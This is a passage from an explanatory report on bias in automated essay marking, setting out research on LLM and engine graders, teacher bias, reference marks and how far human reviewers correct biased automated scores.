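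Gayed's study is larger and covers 11 first languages, with 1,100 essays for each. The model was trained on 480 human-marked essays on other topics. Within each band assigned by the official raters, it scored writers with European first languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than writers with East Asian ones. It moved 52 per cent of low-band essays by European-language writers up to a higher band, but only 34 per cent of those by East Asian-language writers. Its QWK was still above the usual minimum.

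Some of this gap is probably not bias. The bands are wide, so a group that writes better on average will tend to have more of its essays near the top of each band. Gayed acknowledges this explanation, and the figures fit it well. The model scored only four groups above the average for their band (German, Hindi, French and Spanish speakers), and these groups also had the most high-band essays. The four groups it scored furthest below the average (Japanese, Arabic, Korean and Chinese speakers) had the fewest. Measuring how much bias remains would require reference marks on a finer scale.

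The amount of training data from a group can also matter. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained engines to score middle-school students' science answers. They found no bias against English learners when the training data included roughly 1,000 or 30,000 of them, but say there could be a problem with only about 200. The amount of training data can't explain every deviation, though. In Gayed's study, Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers of the training essays, yet their scores deviated in opposite directions.

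Experiments that change the style of an answer produce much larger effects. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 correct answers in standard English, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of each, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked everything out of 10 with explicit instructions to ignore grammar and style. The essays still lost marks:

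| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama | Average loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the losses were small and mostly not significant. A correct equation is easy to recognise in any style, but the models also gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, so that part of the test could hardly have detected a penalty. Jadhav and colleagues didn't have teachers mark the altered essays, so we don't know how much a person with the same instructions would have taken off. Still, a slight weakening of the argument is unlikely to explain a loss of almost two points out of ten, so telling a model to ignore style may not work.

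Cues about a student's background have less consistent effects. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper from April 2026, eight older models marked two versions of the same mathematics work 30 times each. One version mentioned quinoa from an expensive supermarket, and the other mentioned rice from a discount shop. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the wealthier-sounding version 10 points more out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 2 points more. The other six models showed no significant difference, but several of them gave full marks to work that was one-third wrong, so neither version could have scored higher. The 30 repeats establish how two models treated this pair of samples, but the experiment used no other pair, so it is weak evidence of how they would mark other students' work.

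Demographic cues can also raise marks. *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, another 2026 conference paper, tested ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 on writing by 652 adolescents. Several groups, including transgender students, got higher scores when the prompt included demographic information. Adding a rubric lowered scores, and the two effects roughly cancelled out when the prompt contained both. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), an engine given demographic labels with the essays scored girls 0.13 points higher on average than the same kind of engine without labels. Students without a disability gained the same amount, so the labels seem to have raised marks generally rather than for a particular group.

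An unearned bonus for a disadvantaged group is still differential treatment, even if it cancels out a penalty for the group's style. A school can easily remove names and labels before the software receives the essay, but it can't remove a student's way of writing. The evidence on style and first language is also more worrying than the evidence on names.

None of these results transfers safely to another model or even to another prompt. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models with downloadable weights a short extra instruction to mark harshly. On a computer vision exam, the errors of 14 models became unacceptably large, and three models gave almost everyone zero. On a machine learning exam, the same instruction improved the marking of seven models, because they had been too generous before. A school that edits its prompt after a bias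 test should therefore run the test again.

### What studies of teachers have found

Older experiments mostly found bias in teachers' marks. A 2016 meta-analysis by Malouff and Thorsteinsson pooled about 20 experiments in which graders had irrelevant information about a student, such as ethnicity, attractiveness or earlier performance. Students about whom graders had less favourable information got marks about a third of a standard deviation lower. That figure combines the effects of all these kinds of information, so it isn't an estimate of ethnic bias alone.

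Two newer experiments found no effect of names on marks. In one of them, *Fairness in Grading*, Alne, Herstad and Reiling (2024) had 203 teachers mark one class's mathematics and Norwegian assignments. The researchers randomly assigned names that signalled gender and ethnicity, and a control group of teachers marked anonymous copies. They found no statistically significant bias, even among teachers with stronger implicit biases against foreign or male names. But different teachers gave identical assignments quite different grades, so a student's grade would have depended more on the teacher than on the name on the assignment.

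In France, 631 teachers marked an essay by a fictitious student with a French or a North African name and recommended an academic track. According to preliminary results in *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?*, the essay marks didn't differ by origin, but the teachers discriminated against students with North African names when recommending a track and judging potential. Perhaps prejudice affects judgments more when the criteria are vague, which would fit Quinn's experiment, where a racial gap appeared on a vague rating scale but not with a clear rubric. If so, a school that finds no bias in its teachers' essay marks shouldn't assume their predictions and recommendations are equally fair.

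In these experiments, teachers marked strangers' work and nothing depended on the result. Studies of real grades avoid that problem, but they need another measure to compare teachers' grades with. Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026), in *Discrimination in Grading?*, compared German report grades with anonymously marked national tests for about 93,000 students in German and 81,000 in mathematics. Students who were born abroad, or had a parent who was, did worse on both measures, but the gap was smaller in the teachers' grades, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in mathematics. Teachers therefore seem to have favoured these students relative to their test results.

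About half of the difference arose because minority students were more often in classes or schools with lenient grading. German report grades also include oral participation, which the tests don't measure, so some students may have earned part of the other half. The difference was larger among teachers who said they demand much less from weaker students. Students from poor families without an immigrant background also benefited. Bredtmann and colleagues warn that generous grades can reflect low expectations, which may harm students later.

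*Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, a British study by Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, found bias in teachers' grades by comparing students on either side of a grade boundary. Teachers had to give every student a grade and rank the students within each grade, so the lowest-ranked student with an A and the highest-ranked student with a B were next to each other in the teacher's own ordering. If background played no part, similar kinds of students should appear just above and just below the boundary, but higher-income and female students appeared more often just above it. Students just above the boundary were also significantly more likely to go to university and to get their first-choice degree.

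Results for ethnicity depend heavily on the statistical method. Many studies compare the grades teachers give to minority and majority students with the same test score, and they usually find that minority students get lower grades. But test scores are partly luck. Suppose two students both score 70, one from a group that averages 75 and the other from a group that averages 55. The second student's 70 is more likely to include good luck, so a fair teacher would on average give that student a somewhat lower grade. Bredtmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study of American teachers by Zhu that corrects for this. After the correction, teachers rated Black students higher than white students with the same test performance.

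There is no single human baseline to compare a machine with, because teachers in one country may favour a group that teachers elsewhere mark down. A school that wants to know whether its own teachers are biased has to test them. A name test is the most practical way, since it needs no reference mark.

### Why a human mark is an imperfect reference

Most tests of differential error treat a human mark as the truth, although two people often disagree about the same script. In the study by Habibullah and colleagues, two people independently marked each of 570 students' computer vision exams, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The average difference was 0.85 for the most consistent pair of markers and 3.55 for the least consistent. The best model differed from the average of the two human marks by only 1.64. That comparison favours the model somewhat, because averaging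 two marks cancels part of the human error. Even so, a machine's disagreement with a single teacher is, on its own, poor evidence that the machine is wrong.

Statisticians deal with this by defining a "true score", the average mark a script would get from a very large number of human markers. Nobody can observe it, but Casabianca and colleagues explain how to estimate a machine's error against it when at least some scripts have two human marks:

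error against the true score = error against one human mark − error of the human marks

All three terms are averages of squared differences. On one picture-description task, two human raters' marks had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, while the machine's marks had a correlation of 0.99 with the estimated true score. The usual statistics can also make a machine's marks look more accurate than they are. Casabianca and colleagues describe another item on which the machine predicted the true score poorly, even though its QWK of 0.86 and SMD of 0.01 were both well within the tolerances.

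Averaging the scores of more markers gives a more reliable reference mark. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.70, the averages of two separate teams of four would correlate at about 0.90. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) describes a collection of French exam essays with so many raters that no single one determined more than about 10 per cent of the final score. In the main collection, each rater typically determined half. Few schools could pay for that many markers on every script, but a reference set of a few hundred scripts needs them only once for each type of question.

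Averaging removes only the errors that markers don't share, however many markers take part. If most of them take half a mark off for the same dialect, the true score as defined here is also half a mark too low, and a fairer engine would look biased in favour of students who write in that dialect.

The method of comparison can also create a gap or hide one. If a school matches students on their human mark, as Gayed did with the three bands, luck and wide bands make the lower-scoring group look undermarked. If it compares average errors, as in the ETS study, an engine that avoids extreme marks seems to treat the higher-scoring group unfairly. These distortions are in opposite directions, so a gap that appears in both calculations is more convincing than a gap in only one.

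A school can check human marks for bias before using them as the standard for judging grading software. It can remove names from the scripts, have at least two people mark each one independently, and mix in pairs of essays that make the same argument in different styles. If the markers give the informal or non-native version a lower mark when the rubric says that style doesn't count, they need training before the school uses their marks.

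## Whether adding a reviewer reduces bias

When a person reviews an automated mark, the final mark usually combines the automated assessment with the reviewer's judgement. Its fairness therefore depends on how biased each one is and how much the reviewer's judgement influences the final mark.

### A simple model of review

The following model is an illustration, not a finding. Suppose the software under-marks a group of students by d, compared with equally good work by everyone else. A reviewer who marked the same work without seeing the automated marks would under-mark the group by h. The final mark gives the reviewer's own judgement a weight of w and the automated mark the remaining weight, 1 − w. A reviewer who approves every mark unread has a weight of 0, and one who ignores the software has a weight of 1. After the review, the group is still behind by:

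remaining gap = (1 − w) × d + w × h

If the software under-marks the group by 0.30 standard deviations, different reviewers would leave these gaps:

| Reviewer's own bias (h) | Weight of the reviewer's judgement (w) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.37 |

A reviewer with a bias of 0.10 is much fairer than the software. But she removes only 0.04 of the gap if she mostly accepts the automated marks, and 0.14 if she mostly relies on her own reading. A reviewer with a bias of 0.40 widens the gap, and would widen it more if he relied more on his own reading.

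In general, review narrows the gap in marks by w × (d − h), where w is the weight given to the reviewer's judgment, d is the software's bias and h is the reviewer's. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer is less biased than the software and independent of it. A school that urges its staff to override more often, without knowing how biased they are, may widen the gap by giving more weight to reviewers who are more biased than the software.

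The reviewer's bias can also favour the group. In Germany, Bredtmann and colleagues found a smaller gap between minority and majority students in teachers' grades than in anonymously marked tests. If a reviewer would over-mark the group by 0.10 (h = −0.10) and has a weight of 0.7, the remaining gap is 0.02. The two biases nearly cancel out in the group averages, but a student whose work the software marked correctly still gets too high a mark, and a student whom it badly under-marked still gets too low a mark.

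The formula assumes that the reviewer gives the software the same weight for every student. If she doesn't, review can create a gap between groups that neither her own marks nor the software's had. Suppose the software marks everyone one point too low. The reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the error for group A but only 30 per cent for group B, perhaps because she expects group B to get low marks. Group A's marks end up 0.4 points too low and group B's 0.7.

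### How teachers corrected a wrong mark

In the most relevant experiment on how much teachers correct, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*) asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to review a deliberately wrong mark. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a list of which were correct. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI system.

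The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved. The researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark, in either direction:

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed it came from AI. The headline estimate is that the distance was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, larger after adjustment for county, subject and the teachers' characteristics. Without adjustment, the difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted estimate is 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the data are consistent with either figure.

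When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference (adjusted estimate −0.11, interval −0.63 to 0.41). The interval includes the effect found for harsh marks, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on lenient ones. In a combined analysis, Goulas and colleagues found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks, but the separate estimates are too imprecise to show this on their own.

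The label mattered less than teachers' general failure to correct the mark fully. The suggested mark was three points off, and even teachers who thought a colleague had made the harsh mistake ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average. Roughly half of the error remained, although the teachers had a list of the correct answers.

Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so we don't know what they would have given without one. The researchers favour the obvious explanation, that teachers anchored on the 5, but some may have thought that a wrong answer deserved partial credit, or been reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10. The same researchers have registered a trial that would help, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). They plan to compare about 500 teachers who see no suggestion with 500 who see an AI mark and 500 who see an AI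 mark with a short explanation. Some of the AI marks will be accurate and some not. The registry entry has no results, and this trial doesn't vary the student's identity either.

### Why the AI label mattered, and for whom

After entering their mark, the teachers in the completed experiment rated whoever had suggested the 5 on five qualities: ability, intent, fairness, responsibility, and whether the reasoning was understandable. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect each rating explained. For harsh marks, perceived ability explained about 73 per cent of the effect and perceived responsibility about 47 per cent. These total more than 100 per cent because the two ratings overlap. The other three ratings did not explain a significant share.

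The researchers conclude that teachers let a harsh AI mark stand when they think the system is competent. I would not rely much on this explanation.

The teachers gave their ratings after they had decided on a mark, so they may have been justifying it. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague for both harsh and lenient marks, though the difference was smaller for harsh marks. It is hard to see how teachers could defer more to the AI because they thought it more able, if on average they thought it less able.

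For lenient marks, all five ratings mattered. Teachers thought less of the AI than of the colleague, and this seems to have led them to correct its lenient marks more. Still, the label's total effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The extra deference to harsh AI marks was 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers, and 0.49 among those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Teaching experience made no significant difference. The confidence intervals of some of these groups overlap, so this evidence doesn't justify choosing reviewers by age or degree. It does suggest that confidence with technology is not a good reason to choose someone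 as a reviewer.

The experiment was artificial in ways that could shift the result in either direction. The list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out, whereas someone reviewing an essay has to judge its quality. Each teacher marked a single exercise in an online survey that took about seven minutes, and no real student's result depended on it. Teachers might take more care with their own students, or less when they have many scripts to review before a deadline. The sample was also older and more highly educated than Greek teachers generally, and the researchers tested only one suggested mark and one size of error.

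### What follows for a group that the software under-marks

The Greek experiment tested whether teachers correct errors. It did not vary who the student was, so any conclusion about bias against groups has to be inferred from it, though the inference is fairly straightforward.

If software under-marks a group, the reviewer has to raise that group's marks. The teachers were more inclined to leave harsh marks too low when the marks were labelled as AI than when the same marks were labelled as a colleague's. Suppose the software under-marks the group by 0.30 standard deviations and the reviewers have no bias of their own. If they correct about 47 per cent of the error, as the teachers did with harsh AI marks, a gap of 0.16 remains. If they correct 54 per cent, as the teachers did with a colleague's harsh marks, the gap is 0.14. The difference between the labels is small, and in both cases the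 group keeps about half of its disadvantage.

A gap can also arise because the software marks everyone else too generously. Teachers in the experiment were no better at lowering generous marks than at raising harsh ones, so we shouldn't expect reviewers to remove that kind of gap either.

Real reviewers may well correct less than half, because bias against a group may average only half a point across many scripts and rarely looks like a three-point mistake. Two competent teachers often disagree by more than half a point, so each mark looks defensible on its own.

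Suppose the software under-marks a group by an average of 0.6 points out of 20. An unbiased reviewer marks each script herself before seeing the automated mark. For students outside the group, the difference between the two marks averages zero and has a standard deviation of one point. To avoid quibbling, she changes a mark only if the difference is at least two points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, she changes about 9 per cent of the group's marks, nearly all of them upwards. This reduces the average shortfall from 0.6 to about 0.4 points. Although her own marks are fair and independent, about two-thirds of the bias remains because most of it consists of errors too small for her to act on.

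Reviewers also consider things other than the work. Some of the Greek teachers commented on why AI shouldn't grade, and most of their reservations were that it can't consider a student's circumstances, such as illness, a learning difficulty or an abusive home. One teacher asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher who raises that child's mark acts out of compassion but also gives different marks for the same work. Whether a school wants this depends on what the mark is for, but it should expect some of it whenever reviewers know the students.

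### Biased advice in hiring and lending

No published experiment appears to have tested whether teachers correct automated marks that are biased against a group. Researchers have run such experiments on decisions about job and loan applicants.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in 2023 with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The "applicants" were 528 people who had added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if their applicant had performed well. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender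 and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, but they did not follow either closely. Even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

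Although the AI's influence was weak, it changed which applicants were disadvantaged. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair system, while with the generic system they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality. German professionals preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italian applicants, and these preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. This means that fair software may not make people fair, but also that the professionals did not use the AI to discriminate more precisely.

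In interviews afterwards, the professionals said their role was to represent their employer. They were unwilling to challenge the organisation's guidelines, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

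A study at the University of Washington found much stronger deference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform and had usable data from 528 of them. Each had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with equally good qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants therefore had to choose either more white or more non-white candidates, and the researchers recorded which. The AI recommendations were simulated, with a bias that the researchers controlled. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

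| Simulated recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

In terms of the model, these reviewers had almost no bias of their own, since they chose both groups equally often without AI. But they had almost no independence either, since they reproduced the bias almost exactly when the recommendations were moderately biased. When the AI recommended only one group, they resisted a little, equivalent to giving their own judgement a weight of about 0.2. For badly paid jobs, the weight was about 0.3.

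Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because Wilson and colleagues excluded every trial in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate. Scepticism didn't reliably protect people from the AI's influence. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still much less likely to choose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations first seemed to shift choices about 13 per cent away from stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

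### How far these results apply to marking

An employer choosing between applicants predicts how they will perform, while a marker judges work that already exists. In the European experiment, gender and nationality helped the generic system predict performance, so professionals who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it that a marker doesn't have. The professionals also saw each applicant's gender and nationality, but a school can hide both from its reviewers.

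The American experiment probably exaggerates how much a marker would defer when the software makes an obvious mistake. The candidates were equally good, so participants could sensibly let the AI's recommendation settle the tie. A marker who reads an excellent essay with a failing mark has a reason to disagree with the software.

But small biases in marks do occur in near-ties. A teacher who can't decide between 13 and 14 has as little reason to reject the software's suggestion as someone choosing between two equal CVs. If it suggests 13 slightly too often for one group, the teacher will usually agree, and each decision will be reasonable. The participants in the American study could see both groups side by side, but a teacher who reviews scripts one at a time may never notice the pattern.

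This may also partly explain why the two experiments found such different levels of deference. The European professionals chose between applicants who really differed in age, education, income and interview score, so they had grounds for their own opinion. But they were also professionals with money at stake, so the comparison doesn't establish that the differences between applicants made them less deferential.

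In the European experiment, professionals using the generic system knew that it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as others followed the fair system. A school that warns its teachers that grading software may be biased therefore shouldn't assume that they will correct the bias.

### Cases where people did correct the machine

The best evidence that human review can reduce bias comes from child protection. Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that gives each report of suspected neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. They see the score and then decide whether to investigate the family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children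 whose families were selected for investigation was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 under the score alone.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises an extended analysis by the team, which gives somewhat different figures. The score alone would have led to investigations of 68 per cent of the Black children and 50 per cent of the white children, a difference of 18 points. The staff investigated 50 and 43 per cent respectively, a difference of 7 points. Before the tool existed, the difference was 9 points.

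These figures don't fit the simple model. If staff alone produce a gap of 9 and the score alone would produce 18, any fixed mixture should produce a gap between 9 and 18. The actual gap was 7. Something else may have changed after 2016, or staff may have followed the score where it made their decisions more consistent and overridden it where it was unfair. The interviews suggest that they overrode at least some unfair scores. Most staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, which Black families more often have. Few said they were trying to reduce racial disparities. Staff read the records to understand the family's present situation, and didn't automatically count an old conviction against a parent.

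In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compare decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. They call the comparison with the score alone purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. Reports about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was concentrated among cases with high scores, where the tool recommended an investigation by default. This finding that the tool made people's decisions fairer is compatible with the emphasis Cheng and colleagues place on people correcting the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful, but their method answers the more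 practical question of what happened when the county adopted it.

A smaller racial gap isn't necessarily a fairer one, since the children in the two groups may face different risks. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimate the racial gap among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, and find that it shrank too. They cite another encouraging finding from the same county, that staff followed the tool's recommendations less often than usual when a technical fault caused it to display wrong scores.

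Staff in Allegheny County had two advantages that reviewers of marks often lack. They had information that the tool didn't use, such as what the caller had said about the family, whereas a marker usually reads the same essay that the software processed. The staff also had a specific idea of what the tool got wrong, so they knew which scores to distrust. A teacher who knows that an engine undervalues non-native phrasing could also identify scores to distrust, but a general suspicion of software is much less useful for this.

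Experience of working without the tool may also help. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of the same kind of work, reports that less experienced staff made decisions closer to the scores than senior staff who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The Greek experiment found no effect of experience, but its teachers had taught for 20 years on average, and nearly all must have learned to mark without AI. Teachers who have only ever reviewed automated marks might be less independent.

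Human reviewers don't always reduce disparities. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Albright of American judges who decided whether defendants had to pay bail to go free before trial. The judges overrode a risk tool more for some kinds of defendant than others, and the resulting decisions were more racially unequal than either the tool's recommendations or the judges' earlier decisions.

There is also some evidence that people override marks when they look closely. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), human tutors checked 277 solutions that an AI system had marked and changed 34 per cent of the scores. However, they were checking the system's accuracy for a study, so they were probably more attentive than a teacher would be at the end of term.

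*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) used a different procedure for handwritten university exams. A person and an AI agent marked the papers separately, the person without seeing the AI's marks, and reviewers then examined their disagreements. Of 19 decisions, seven changed the AI's mark, eight changed the person's mark to match the AI's, three changed the person's mark for other reasons, and one changed nothing. Because the person had already chosen a mark, each disagreement was visible and somebody had to resolve it. The reviewers judged the AI right slightly more often than the person, so an independent human mark shouldn't always override the AI's.

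Neither of these marking studies reports whether the corrections helped some groups of students more than others. They show that people can correct automated marks, which is necessary for reducing bias but isn't enough.

### A trial that combines student names with AI assistance

The most direct test so far exists only as a plan. AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), an entry in the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials, describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali with 3,000 teachers. Each teacher marks one real, handwritten student script. The researchers randomly vary the student's name on it and the help that the teacher has:

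| Help while marking | Planned number of teachers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 |
| An ordinary AI chatbot | 1,000 |
| An AI assistant trained to give fair guidance | 500 |
| An AI assistant trained to give harsh guidance | 500 |

This design lets the researchers measure how much the name changes the mark when teachers work alone, and whether the difference shrinks or grows when they have AI. The trial was due to run from 23 January to 10 July 2026. The entry dates from January and lists the trial as still in development. The team does not appear to have published any results by early December. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the announcement of the Greek experiment, describes the effect of AI on teachers' biases as a question for future projects.

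Even with 3,000 teachers, the trial could miss a modest effect. Suppose it uses two kinds of name in equal numbers, so that each of the larger groups has 500 teachers per kind of name. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the name gap between two of these groups, the change must be at least:

2.8 × √(4 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.25 standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the earlier sample-size formula, and the 4 comes from comparing four averages. For the fair assistant, with 500 teachers in total, the change would have to be about 0.31. Two recent experiments found no effect of names on teachers' marks. If the teachers in this trial already have little or no name bias, AI can't reduce it by a quarter of a standard deviation, and a result of "no significant change" would be weak evidence about schools where teachers are more biased.

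The trial also cannot show whether teachers remove bias that comes from the AI, only whether AI reduces the teachers' own bias. The trained assistants are fair or harsh in general, and nothing in the entry suggests that they treat any group differently. To test whether teachers remove the AI's bias, the researchers would have to give them automated marks that are too low for only one group of students, and measure how much of the shortfall remains after their review.

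## How to choose which scripts a person marks

Few exam boards can afford to have people mark everything. When Texas added essays to every grade of its state reading test, officials estimated that marking by people alone would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Each way of choosing scripts for people to mark finds some errors and leaves others:

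| Scripts that people mark | Errors they can find | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Every script | Any error the marker recognises | Errors the marker shares with the software |
| A random sample | Faults that affect many scripts | Most errors on single scripts |
| Scripts the software is unsure about | Errors on borderline or unusual work | Confident mistakes |
| Scripts near a grade boundary | Small errors that change a grade | Large errors far from the boundary |
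| Scripts where two marks disagree | Large mistakes by either marker | Mistakes both markers make |
| Scripts someone contests | Errors that somebody notices and can afford to challenge | Marks that are too high, and errors nobody notices |

### Every script, or only those where two marks disagree

DESE pairs a person with the software on every grade 10 essay. People also mark all short written answers, and two people mark each high school mathematics and science answer.

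If a person marks every script, the comparison can expose errors even in marks to which the software assigned complete confidence. A third reader then needs to look only at scripts where the two marks differ widely. This method misses errors that both markers make, and most small ones. If a programme accepts two marks within a point of each other, a half-point penalty for one group's style will rarely lead to a third reading.

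New Jersey gradually stopped having a person mark every essay. From about 2016, one person and one program marked each piece of writing. By 2025, software alone marked about 90 per cent of essays, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. For the new tests that began in spring 2026, the contractor assumed that people would mark 25 per cent of responses, and the software flags "unusual" or "borderline" ones for them. Jeffrey Hauger, who directed the state's assessments until 2018, says the technology has improved enough to make this a smaller change than people think. That may be true of average accuracy, but a person used to read every essay, and now probably won't read one that the software misjudges without flagging.

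A second automated mark costs much less than a human one, but it is a poor substitute. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the study of handwritten university exams, the AI agent marked 15 papers twice, a week apart. Its two totals for each paper differed by 0.78 marks out of 20 on average, so comparing them would identify some unstable marks. But in both rounds the AI's average was more than a mark higher than the teacher's, which could not be detected by comparing the AI's two sets of marks.

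The same study supports choosing what to mark by question as well as by student. The AI and the teacher gave the same mark to 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but to only 11 of 20 drawings. Two questions about screen refresh rates asked students about misleading advice, and the AI tended to give credit for correct definitions that didn't address that advice. A teacher with an hour to spare would probably find more errors by marking one such question for the whole class than by re-marking a few complete papers.

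### What a random sample can measure

Unless people mark every script, only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the software errs and whether it errs more for some groups. In spring 2024, Texas had people mark a random 9 per cent of essays without seeing the software's marks. The sample included almost 66,000 essays by students still learning English. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the software marked these students' ideas 0.04 standard deviations higher than people did, and white students' ideas 0.02 higher. It marked spelling and grammar 0.01 higher for the English learners and 0.03 lower for white students. These differences are tiny, but they cannot rule out a bias that the software shares with the human scorers.

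When a sample reveals a general fault, students outside the sample benefit too. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected response if the engine's marks stop matching human marks well enough.

A percentage is a bad way to set the sample size. Nine per cent of the Texas essays is about 290,000, but 10 per cent of a school's 300 scripts is only 30. A school should start from the number of scripts it needs from each group. If it takes more than a proportional share from a small group, it has to weight the results when it calculates an overall error rate.

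### The Massachusetts errors of 2025

In 2025, the software that marks essays in the Massachusetts state test gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in July that some students' marks didn't fit their essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. An assistant superintendent re-marked three of them. Two were off by one and two points, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. DESE blamed a temporary technical issue, and its contractor rescored the affected essays. The errors affected 145 districts, which makes about ten essays in each. (DESE spoke of one or two students per district, which doesn't fit its own total.)

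The state already had people re-mark 10 per cent of essays as a check. If the errors fell at random, the 75,000 essays in the check included about 140 wrongly marked ones, and almost certainly between 105 and 175. Bad luck therefore can't explain why the check didn't reveal the fault.

Ordinary disagreement is a more likely explanation. On the ACT, two trained people give different marks for ideas and analysis to about a third of essays. At that rate, the check would produce about 24,000 disagreements without any fault, and the 140 errors would raise the disagreement rate from 32.0 to 32.1 per cent. The average mark would hardly change either. Even if all 140 essays had lost six points, the average in the sample would fall by only:

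140 × 6 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 0.01 points

If the marks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the usual tolerance of 0.15 standard deviations is about 0.23 points, or twenty times as much.

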